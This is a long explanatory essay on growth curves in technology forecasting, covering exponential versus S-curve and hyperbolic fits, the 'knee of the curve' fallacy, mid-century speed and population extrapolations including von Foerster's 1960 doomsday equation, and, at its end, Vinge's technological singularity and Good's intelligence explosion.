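# The exponential curve as a picture of the future: Broderick's Spike, Kurzweil's charts and the debate over extrapolation

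## How growth curves work and what their charts show

The technological future is often drawn as a line that runs almost flat and then turns sharply upward. The Australian writer Damien Broderick named this shape "the Spike" in 1997. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous, mainly through the charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book had sold 255,000 copies by 2020, according to *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary page on Kurzweil's website. Both men connected the curve with a coming technological singularity, a point at which technical change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. On Kevin Kelly's site The Technium, the same idea appears as a rising curve that seems to head straight up towards infinity. Critics dispute whether technology grows along such a curve, and for how long it can. Some also deny that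 the upward turn marks any real event, since the choice of axes alone can produce it.

### Exponential growth on two kinds of axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every unit of time, so that it doubles at equal intervals. If x₀ is its value at the start and T is the doubling time, then its value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Exponential growth can be slow or fast. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Computing capacity under Moore's law, which Felten puts at 60% growth a year, doubles in 18 months.

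Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line that climbs one unit per doubling time. A logarithmic scale puts this on paper by giving equal distances to equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Any exponential becomes a straight line on such a scale, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. A linear scale gives equal distances to equal amounts, and there the same numbers form the familiar upward bend.

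Linear and logarithmic charts each make part of the data hard to see. On a linear chart that spans ten doublings, the starting value is less than a thousandth of the chart's height, so the early history looks flat. A logarithmic chart keeps the early history visible but makes departures from the trend look small. If the axis covers six powers of ten, a quantity that has fallen to half of its trend sits only a twentieth of the chart's height below the line. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) argued that a wide straight band on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart of US economic output had covered up a gentle bend in the data, and that a correlation close to 1 did not prove the straight line right. He scored an S-curve at 1,112 and the exponential at 3,250 on a measure of misfit, where lower is better.

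### Three curves that look similar

The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. With K for the ceiling, m for the date at which the curve reaches half of it, and T for the doubling time in the early phase, the formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T))

As Modis puts it, logistic growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth still remaining. In the standard example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them to breed, and they stop multiplying when the field has no room for more. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny next to the other term, so the formula is approximately K · 2^((t − m)/T), a plain exponential. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats the exponential as the special case of a logistic with an infinitely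 high ceiling.

Hyperbolic growth has the formula

x(t) = C / (s − t)

where C is a constant and s is a fixed date. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time to s halves. With 28 years to go, the first doubling takes 14 years, the next takes 7, the next 3.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 28 years. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix on the historian Michael Bess's website, follows exactly this series to see where a literal reading of some of Kurzweil's figures would lead. By the fifteenth doubling, a century's worth of change takes about eight hours. Bess blames the absurdity on the nature of exponential trends, but the doubling time of an exponential never changes. The series is hyperbolic.

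In double exponential growth the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If R is the time in which the rate doubles, then

x(t) = A · 2^(2^(t/R))

With A equal to 1, the values at intervals of R are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion. The doubling times shrink here too. The doubling from 2 to 4 takes R, and the next three take about 0.58 R, 0.42 R and 0.32 R. But they do not shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so the value is finite at every date.

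| Curve | Doubling time | Shape on a logarithmic scale | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Straight line | No |
| Logistic | Roughly constant at first, then lengthens | Straight, then bends over and goes flat | No |
| Hyperbolic | Halves with every doubling | Bends upward and becomes vertical at s | Yes, at s |
| Double exponential | Shrinks, but the times have no finite sum | Bends upward, as an exponential | No |

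The word "singularity" comes from the mathematics of quantities that become infinite, so only the hyperbolic curve of these four has a literal singularity. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect one in machine intelligence, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected to the second claim in the comments. Human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, so neither man expected an actual infinity. They disagreed about how much growth has accelerated in the past, and Christiano thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates increased very much from today's levels.

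### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote of a "knee of the curve", beyond which exponential growth turns explosive. Amit Patel, who had reached page 10 of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, objected in his 2005 blog post *singularity is near* that exponential curves "do not have knees".

The proof is short. Suppose a linear chart ends at the date E and its vertical axis reaches just as high as the curve does there. At an earlier date t, the curve stands at this fraction of its final height:

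x(t) / x(E) = 2^(−(E − t)/T)

How high the curve appears at any date on the chart depends only on the distance from the right-hand edge, measured in doubling times, and not on the starting value or the calendar year. Anyone who extends the chart by five years and rescales the axis therefore moves the apparent turn five years later. Patel found this observation in a remark by the investor Steve Jurvetson.

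If a quantity doubles every two years, its curve passes a tenth of its final height when E − t equals 2 · log₂ 10, or about 6.6 years before the edge of the chart. This happens in 1993 on a chart that ends in 2000, and in 2013 on a chart of the same quantity that ends in 2020. The interval is the same whether the chart covers 20 years or 40, but the longer chart looks more dramatic because 6.6 years take up only a sixth of its width, compared with a third of the shorter one's.

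Placing the knee at a tenth of the chart's height is arbitrary. Defining it as the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees also fails, because that point depends on how the chart is drawn. It lies 5.6 years before the right edge on a square chart of 20 years and 7.6 years before it on a square chart of 40 years, and stretching the chart moves it again.

The web article *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* gives the example of a quantity that grows by half every year from 1900 to 2100. Charts of each 20-year slice, from 1900–1920 to 2080–2100, have the same shape, with little visible growth in the first decade and a steep rise near the end. On a chart of 2020 to 2100, the steep rise doesn't appear until the 2090s. On a chart of 2023 to 2025, the curve looks almost straight.

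Patel also called exponential curves "scale-free", which a reader, Keith Duggar, corrected. An exponential has a time scale, its doubling time, but no special date. The proof does not rule out turning points in the world. Another reader suggested that the knee is the moment when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, as the internet did in the 1990s. Such moments exist, but they depend on a threshold outside the curve, such as the price at which a household will buy a computer, and finding that threshold requires other information. Modis allowed Kurzweil a similar reading but called it subjective. On a logarithmic chart, by contrast, a bend in the line is a real change in the growth rate.

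### Telling an exponential from an early S-curve

Take an S-curve and the exponential it began as, and divide the first by the second. The formulas above give

S-curve / exponential = 1 − x/K

where x/K is the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached so far. An S-curve at 1% of its ceiling therefore lies 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it lies only 10% below. With a two-year doubling time, a shortfall of 10% amounts to a delay of less than four months. Yet the halfway point is then only about six years off, and at 90% of the ceiling the exponential stands ten times as high as the S-curve.

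Modis calculated the same gap as a percentage of the S-curve. When the S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is 11.1% above it. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, and he thought most readers would agree that the two curves could no longer be confused. They are harder to tell apart in real data, because measurements scatter and the true exponential is unknown. A forecaster has to fit an exponential to the same points, and the fitted curve grows more slowly than the true one, which hides part of the gap. Modis's own example supports this. An exponential fitted cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, and the two diverged only at around 20% of the ceiling.

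Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling of an S-curve, so assuming from the outset that growth will follow one does not solve the problem. In the early phase the curve is approximately K · 2^((t − m)/T), where K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and T is the doubling time. Doubling K and moving m one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged, so the same early points fit both a low ceiling reached soon and a higher one reached later.

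In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the mathematician John D. Cook tested whether standard software could recover the ceiling of an S-curve from partial data. Cook generated 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1 and added random noise. The software found no solution using only the early points, up to about 12% of the ceiling, or using points up to the midpoint. When the points ran well past the midpoint, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and later points narrowed the range to between 0.90 and 1.18. This was a hard test because the noise was large compared with the early values. But a reader who repeated it with 10,000 early points and a different statistical method still got a poor estimate of the ceiling, despite a good estimate of the growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) similarly reports that data from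 the early and middle phases leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

Epidemics provide a test of extrapolation outside computing. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection under lockdown to Spain's daily COVID-19 counts up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its projections ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that cases would peak at all under the measures then in force. Cases peaked around 18 April, after the government had closed non-essential businesses on 30 March. Better data would not have removed the uncertainty, since the forecasts still diverged when Castro and colleagues used simulated counts with no errors. They also warned that a curve that starts to flatten may be approaching a ceiling or passing from a fast exponential to a slower one.

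Plus' *how maths can help you get ahead s curve* describes an early forecast that worked. When the Omicron variant made up less than 2% of British COVID-19 cases, modellers projected its rise to dominance, and later survey data agreed with their timing. But they knew the ceiling in advance, because they were forecasting Omicron's share of all cases, which cannot exceed 100%.

For most technologies nobody knows the ceiling, so the forecaster has to assume one. Modis's S-curve for the number of transistors on a chip put the number at the time at about an eighth of its maximum, but he had assumed at most three more doublings and constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *all exponentials are eventually s curves* wrote that people tend to draw the S-curve with the present at its halfway point, which is badly misleading if the present is really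 at 1%.

### Three questions to ask of a chart

Forecasters call the basic method trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) defines it as finding the line or curve that best fits the historical data and extending it into the future. Assessing such a forecast means asking separately what the author measured, which curve the author fitted, and what justifies extending it.

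The choice of measure can determine the shape of a growth curve. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, even if the ability it measures does. The research organisation METR therefore measures AI systems by their time horizon, which has no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability.

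People with the same data can disagree because they fit different curves to it. METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the midpoint had already passed, in June 2025. The results differ partly because the two groups measured errors on different scales. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error of 10% counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors on the linear scale, where the latest and largest values have the most influence on the fit. They accepted that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

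The reason for extending a curve therefore has to come from something other than the fit. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that the next model after that analysis overtook the S-curve. He generally advises understanding the process that generates the trend. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. For airspeed records, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a given type of engine. When the process is unknown, Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law and expects a trend to last about as long again as it already has. The rule doesn't account for ceilings or causes, so solid knowledge of either should override it.

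## Curves of speed, progress and population, 1952 to 1965

The rising curve was familiar in American science and science fiction more than thirty years before Broderick named it. People used it to plot human achievement in general, the speed of vehicles and world population. A few of their forecasts came true on schedule, but most failed, usually because growth ran into limits that the plotted points did not show, as critics said at the time.

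### Heinlein's curve of human achievement

The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein made predictions for the year 2000 in "Where To?", an article in the February 1952 issue of *Galaxy* magazine. It included a graph that began in 1900, with a solid line for human achievement. Heinlein used that term to cover many things, such as the use of power, the speed of transport and the number of scientists. He drew four possible continuations from the present as dotted lines: an immediate halt, a gradual flattening, a straight line at the current slope, and a curve that kept getting steeper. He chose the steepening curve because there was no known reason for achievement to slow down.

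The continuation that gradually flattens on Heinlein's graph is an S-curve. An early S-curve and an exponential fit the same points about equally well, so fifty years of history could not have shown which was right. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* points out that the graph has no numbers. Achievement has no natural unit, so anyone can make such a line steeper or flatter by counting different things, and no later event could show that Heinlein had picked the wrong continuation.

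*We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, objects to the starting date because 1900 came at the end of a burst of invention, and a graph that started twenty years earlier would have had a different shape. It is also hard to argue that progress sped up steadily from the 1900s to the 1930s. The post attributes the mood of the 1950s to a cluster of steep S-curves that happened to coincide after the war, as others had in the late nineteenth century. People who treated the Depression and the two world wars as interruptions could easily mistake that cluster for a permanent acceleration.

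Heinlein was better at predicting what would not happen by 2000 than what would. By Black Gate's count, he was almost entirely right in ruling out time travel, faster-than-light travel, telepathy on demand and manlike robots by that year. Most of the advances he expected did not appear, including personal flying vehicles, homes on the Moon, a cure for cancer and travel through the solar system for everyone. His best prediction of an advance was a telephone small enough to carry in a handbag.

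### The speed curve and its envelope

Speed has a unit, so events can prove a speed curve wrong. In 1953, by Broderick's later account, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles over time and extended the trend. The trend implied that vehicles would reach orbital speed within about four years, escape Earth's gravity a little later and be able to go to the Moon soon after that. The Air Force analysts found this hard to believe, since no existing rocket came close. But the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 and launched Luna 1, which escaped Earth's gravity, in January 1959. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

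That is a good result for a simple extrapolation, although people tend to retell the trend curves that worked and forget the others. Both superpowers' spending on long-range missiles also helped the forecast come true, because a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent needs only somewhat more speed to reach orbit.

In May 1961 the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine turned such curves into a general way of forecasting in "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", an article in the magazine *Analog*. Stine knew that the record speed of each kind of vehicle follows an S-curve, climbing quickly while engineers improve the design and then leveling off at a limit. By then a different kind of vehicle with a higher limit has usually appeared. Stine drew one line along the tops of these S-curves. Forecasters call this line an envelope, and it can keep rising even though each S-curve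 levels off.

How fast the envelope rises depends on how much better each new vehicle is and how soon it arrives. If each kind has r times the top speed of the one before, and arrives d years after it, then

doubling time of the envelope = d / log₂ r

A tenfold gain every 30 years gives a doubling time of about nine years. The envelope is exponential if the gain and the interval stay the same, and it rises faster than an exponential if the intervals get shorter.

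Record speeds did rise that way for a time. The biophysicist John Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*, put the speed of steam locomotives around 1865 at 60 or 70 miles an hour. The test pilot Chuck Yeager flew at about 700 miles an hour in 1947, so speeds had doubled roughly every 24 years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,000 miles an hour in April 1961, a month before the date on Stine's issue of *Analog*. Between Yeager's flight and Gagarin's, the doubling time was only about three years. Anyone who expected the doubling time to keep shrinking at that pace would have predicted enormous speeds by the 1980s.

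The envelope argument answers the objection that every technology has a limit, but it depends on somebody inventing a successor each time. Past records don't show whether a successor is possible or whether anyone will want it.

### Stine's forecasts

*PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996), a post to a futurist mailing list, quoted Stine's main forecasts and assessed them after 35 years. The most famous was that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speeds by 1982. In 1982 the fastest travellers were astronauts and cosmonauts in Earth orbit, moving about as fast as Gagarin had. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour on their way back from the Moon in 1969, less than 50% faster than Gagarin, and no crew has gone appreciably faster since. Physics already ruled out the forecast in 1961, since nothing can travel faster than light, which moves at about 670 million miles an hour.

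The same kind of curve gave an excellent forecast of orbital flight and an absurd one of speeds beyond that of a Moon flight. It was right about orbital flight because rockets, the next vehicle in the series, already existed in a less powerful form and governments wanted better ones. The forecast of higher speeds failed because engineers had no comparable vehicle under development and few passengers had a destination that required one.

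Stine's energy forecast did much worse. A trend curve led him to expect that within twenty years, by 1981, a single person would control as much energy as the sun generates. The sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. People in 1981 used roughly 2,000 watts each, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 10²³. *This Can't Go On*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, cites a calculation that if humanity's total energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would take about 1,400 years to match the sun's output.

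Stine predicted that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. This would require life expectancy to rise by at least a year every year, and no country has sustained such a rise. Much of the earlier increase came from preventing the deaths of infants and children, a gain that cannot be repeated. The oldest people in Stine's group are still in their twenties, so it is too early to test the prediction against deaths in old age, but the trend he extended does not support it. Sullivan thought the prediction might still turn out largely accurate if nanotechnology succeeded quickly.

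Stine came closest with computers. He put the human brain at four billion neural circuits and thought that engineers might build a digital computer with as many by 1970, either as one large machine or as many small ones linked together. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had more than four billion bits of memory, so if a bit counts as a circuit, Stine's date was about fifteen years too early. His figure for the brain was also too low. Sullivan called it pure guesswork, and neuroscientists now count about 86 billion neurons, with thousands of connections each. Stine also asked whether such machines would think, which a count of circuits could not answer. Sullivan noted in December 1996 that the world's chess champion was still human, but IBM's Deep Blue beat that champion, Garry Kasparov, five months later.

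Sullivan concluded that Stine might be more right than wrong in outline, and recommended the article especially to people who like to put dates on their predictions. That judgment is generous on energy and speed but fair on computing, where growth continued for decades after 1961. Sullivan also approved of the lack of a date on the article's drawing of a lunar colony with a swimming pool and a zoo.

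### Price and Platt reply with the S-curve

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, studied exponential growth in science. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he estimated that the number of scientists and their publications had doubled every ten to fifteen years for about three centuries, a roughly 100,000-fold increase. He pointed out that another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Growth in science therefore had to slow within a few decades, whatever scientists discovered. Price thought that research spending was already passing the midpoint of its S-curve.

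Platt, who taught at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to society in the journal *Science* in August 1965. He accepted that many measures of technology had grown exponentially, but he compared their growth to that of a bacterial colony, which keeps doubling until it begins to use up its food. Because the world is small and money is limited, he expected many of the exponentials to level off within a generation. He thought people were living through a single transition, like adolescence, rather than the start of an endless acceleration.

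Travel was Platt's clearest case. He wrote that people switch from land to air travel at about 100 miles an hour and are in orbit at about 17,000, so the acceleration was finished. Passengers could already reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day, and he argued that cutting that to six hours or one could never again make as great a difference. His forecast has held for sixty years. Airliners still fly at about 600 miles an hour, and the supersonic Concorde, more than twice as fast, left service in 2003 without a successor.

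Platt's answer to the envelope argument is clearest in his discussion of particle accelerators. Their energies had risen from about 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s to 30 billion in the 1960s, a factor of ten every seven years, because physicists kept inventing new types of machine. This was an envelope of the kind Stine described. Platt doubted that it could rise by another factor of 100,000 in the next 35 years, because even a machine of 1,000 billion electron volts might take a major share of the world's spending on physics. The largest accelerator in 2000, the Tevatron near Chicago, had beams of almost exactly that energy. The old trend would have required beams about 3,000 times as energetic. So an envelope can also reach a ceiling, even while physicists still have ideas for better machines.

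Platt's method failed for computers. He estimated that their speed and capacity had grown about 100,000 times in twenty years. Designers told him they expected another factor of 10 or 100, and he argued that the speed of light would soon set a limit, since signals have to travel between a machine's parts. The fastest computer of 1964 performed about 3 million arithmetic operations a second, and the Cray-2 managed about 2 billion in 1985. That gain of some 600 times was more than the designers expected but much less than 100,000. Speeds kept rising after that because engineers made the parts smaller, which shortened the distances, and ran many processors side by side. By 2022 the fastest machine performed more than a billion billion operations a second.

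The speed of light does limit computers, but Platt misjudged how far away that limit was and how much designers could do within it. He also found it hard to see how computers, even if they became far more powerful, could change daily life as much as they already had. Although he expected an S-curve, he still had to guess the height of its ceiling, so he made the same error as people who expected no S-curve.

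Platt used a plain exponential for population. With a doubling time of 40 years, the 3 billion people of his day would become 6 billion by 2000 and 12 billion by 2040. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.2 billion. Platt did not expect the later numbers to come true. He said birth control pills and intrauterine devices had made it much easier for countries to slow their growth than experts had believed five years earlier.

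### A population that reaches infinity

Stine had also predicted that the planet would run out of room for everybody early in the twenty-first century. Half a year earlier, *Science* had published *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

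The paper starts with a population in ideal conditions. If N is the number of individuals and a is the birth rate minus the death rate, then

dN/dt = a · N

If the growth rate per head, a, is constant, the population, N, grows exponentially. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the example of bacteria in a warm dish with unlimited nutrients. To allow for crowding, biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises. The simplest version of that assumption gives an S-curve, which had matched experiments with fruit flies in milk bottles.

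Von Foerster and colleagues made the opposite assumption for humans. Animals that cannot communicate well compete with one another for what there is. People can form coalitions, and in the language of game theory, a fully cooperating humanity resembles a single player whose opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be a more capable one, because it has more people to solve its problems. As evidence the authors offered the long build-up of societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

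a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. When k is 1, twice as many people have twice the growth rate, and the result is ordinary hyperbolic growth.

To find the three unknown numbers, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

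N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. The standard they set themselves in the theory was modest. They had proposed that growth might depend weakly on population, and the data gave them a growth rate almost exactly proportional to it.

The margin of error on the final date was 5.5 years either way, or from about May 2021 to May 2032. The authors argued that the date was robust, since Charlemagne could have used the same method to find it within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They also said they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That percentage is misleading because their chart used a logarithmic axis for the time left until doomsday, on which the two thousand years of data span about one and a half powers of ten and doomsday itself is infinitely far away.

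The formula also gives an absurd result when extended backwards, which the authors enjoyed. It puts the first human, with N equal to 1, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. For the year 1 it gives about 95 million people, while most present-day estimates are between 170 and 300 million. The good fit therefore also depended on the historical estimates available in 1960.

The authors used the result to tease both sides in the debate over population. They wrote that the optimists were right to expect technology to keep feeding everyone, since it had done so for over a hundred generations, and that the pessimists were wrong to expect famine, because our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. This departed from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who had argued around 1800 that hunger keeps populations in check.

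### The formula and the real population

The formula gives the following populations, in billions, next to rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the predictions appeared remarkably accurate until around 1993, when the real population began to fall behind. The table is consistent with this, but it also shows that the formula's earlier predictions were too low. The real population was more than a tenth above them in the 1970s, and the formula did not catch up until the 1990s.

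The forecast's failure showed in growth rates long before it showed in population totals. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. Under the formula, the rate should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but in 1990 it was below 2% and falling. The forecast's central assumption had failed twenty years earlier, yet the 1990 total was still within 6% of the formula, because a change in the growth rate takes decades to show in the total.

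The formula also had to fail for biological reasons. By Shendruk's calculation, it implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months at the close of 2025, which is shorter than the nine months of a human pregnancy. No amount of cooperation or food could have produced such rapid growth, so the formula could only have described a limited period.

The trend ended because births fell. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. His criticism is true of the formula, in which a larger and more capable population always grows faster. Better technology kept more children alive, as von Foerster expected, but people with better prospects and access to contraception also chose to have smaller families. According to DeGeurin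 (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, the world now has about 8.3 billion people, and demographers in dozens of countries worry about too few births.

The end of the paper, however, does discuss smaller families. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. By the paper's calculation, this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. It mentions laws and heavy taxes as proposals that others had made. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments, most notoriously China's, used coercion to reduce births, but in much of the world the rate fell without any such mechanism.

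One reader had anticipated this in a letter to von Foerster in November 1960, which MacEachern (2026) describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. She lived in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, and was pregnant again in middle age when she did not want to be. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wished for, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. Two thousand years of population totals could not show that unwanted pregnancies were one reason births were so high. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all she had said.

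### How seriously the authors meant the date

The press took the date at face value, or pretended to. Science News (1960) covered the paper on 19 November under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*. Newspapers around the world discussed it, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly worked it into his comic strip *Pogo*.

The choice of 13 November was a joke. Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the science did not support such precision. Rounded to two decimal places, 2026.87 could mean any day from 12 to 16 November, which includes Friday the 13th. The margin was 5.5 years, so the choice of day made no scientific difference.

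It is harder to tell whether the authors believed the rest of the forecast, partly because von Foerster never publicly explained himself at the time. MacEachern told Gibbs that he did not think they believed humanity would end on that day. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern sees that stagecraft in the paper. In von Foerster's archive, MacEachern found that the authors had planned to have humanity "choke" to death before they settled on squeezing. Von Foerster defended the paper in *Science* in a serious tone, and wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before he learned that the letter was a joke. He never wrote about human population again.

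The argument resumed in 2026, the year of the predicted "doomsday", when Javier Birchenall reassessed the paper in *Science* under the title "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, described Birchenall's assessment in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). According to Rocha, Birchenall credited the authors with an original model that had early successes, and described its eventual failure. Rocha thought that this took the forecast too literally. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can adapt, and to press people to limit population growth before the planet's resources did it for them.

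Rocha's testimony is first-hand, but it relies on memories of conversations held decades after the paper. The paper supports much of it. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and its last section is about how to stop that growth. It is less clear that the authors meant to discredit extrapolation, since they spent several paragraphs defending the accuracy of their own. Most likely, they thought the formula described the past well, meant their warning about population seriously, and chose the date and the infinite population to make people read the paper. If so, the fall in births refutes the formula as a forecast, but not their view that people could change course.

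### The same shape in world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published in 2020 by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world economic output from 10,000 BC onward. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, much as it rose with the number of people in von Foerster's. The model included random shocks to allow for wars, plagues and lucky periods. The fitted curve became infinite within this century, with a median date of 2047. Karnofsky suggests reading that result as the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits, and acknowledges that people still debate whether Roodman fitted the right shape.

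Estimates of world output are only partly new evidence for hyperbolic growth, because they overlap with the population estimates. For most of history, better harvests led to larger populations rather than higher incomes, so income per person barely changed. Estimates of world output before about 1800 are therefore close to estimates of population multiplied by a constant, and a curve that fits one series over those centuries will also fit the other.

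Scott Alexander plotted the time the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020, using logarithmic scales for both. For thousands of years the points lay near a straight line that headed for a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 they left the line, and doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander concluded that the singularity had been cancelled. He argued that more people had produced more inventions, which had supported more people, until population growth slowed and this stopped the economy's acceleration.

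A reader objected that the chart's appearance depends on counting years back from 2020. On Alexander's axis, the years from 1960 to 2010 take up almost eight tenths of a power of ten. If the axis counted back from 2100, they would take up about two tenths, and the recent points would bunch together close to the old trend. But Paul Christiano had already plotted growth against the size of the economy, which requires no reference date, and the break appeared there too.

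The break is also visible on ordinary axes. World output doubled about three times between 1960 and the early 2020s. The first doubling took roughly 15 years and the next two about 25 years each. On a simple hyperbola that began with a 15-year doubling, the second would have taken seven and a half years and the third less than four, so all three would have been over by 1986. The slowdown has a known cause. Births fell, which broke the feedback that had made earlier growth hyperbolic. An economist who fits a single curve to twelve thousand years can treat sixty slow years as chance, but the known cause is a strong reason not to take the date of 2047 as a forecast.

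Karnofsky compares two charts of the same output data on logarithmic axes, and his argument does not rely on the date. On the chart that starts in 1950, the line is nearly straight, which makes growth of a few percent a year look normal. On the chart that starts in 5000 BC, the line has become almost vertical. Even today's growth could not continue for another 8,200 years, because at 2% a year the economy would then be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky therefore expects growth to end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion that soon leaves no room for further growth.

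Explosive growth would require something to restore the old feedback between output and the number of minds at work. Karnofsky suggests that digital copies of people or sufficiently advanced AI could do this, since either could multiply far faster than a human population. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same physical limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within about 20 years.

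## Broderick names the Spike, 1993 to 2001

The idea that thinking machines could make growth explosive is older than the charts of world output. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, presented it to a NASA symposium in March 1993 as the "technological singularity". Damien Broderick brought it to general readers in 1997 and called it the Spike, after the shape of a line on a chart. He knew most of the objections to extrapolating from such lines and wrote many of them down.

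### Vinge's singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

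Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and more intelligent than people, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, so Vinge based his dates on the steady growth of computing power.

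The next step did not depend on that trend. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, and Vinge expected a superhuman mind to bring a similar leap. Such a mind could also design an even better one in less time. The British mathematician I. J. Good had called this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first superhuman machine before 2000. In Good's and Vinge's argument, each machine designs its successor, whereas human engineers had to design every new vehicle in Stine's envelope of speeds.

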